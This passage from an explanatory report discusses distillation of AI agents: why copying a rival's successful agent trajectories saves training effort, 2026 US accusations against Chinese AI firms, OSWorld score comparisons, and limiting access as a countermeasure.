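Such records are valuable because agents rarely succeed at hard tasks during training. If a weak agent solves a certain kind of task on 1% of its attempts, it needs about 100 attempts to produce one good example to learn from. A rival's agent that is available for a fee and solves the same kind of task on 60% of its attempts needs fewer than two on average. A developer that copies the rival's agent still has to pay for access, remove bad examples and train its own model, but it avoids most of the failed attempts.

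On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

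Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

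The OSWorld results fit either account. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its official run in March 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% six weeks later. Distillation could help explain the short gap, but Moonshot had also been developing computer use with the University of Hong Kong, and their joint model had scored 45.0% by October 2025. An investigator would need Moonshot's training data, or a comparison between models trained with and without outputs from American models, to separate the two causes.

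Unlike the other channels, distillation requires continuing access to the agent. A video or test score may prove that an agent works, but it gives rivals almost nothing to train on. A developer can therefore announce what an agent can do and still reduce the risk of distillation by limiting who may use it and watching for suspicious volumes of requests. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations would have reduced this risk, although Anthropic's stated concern was hacking.
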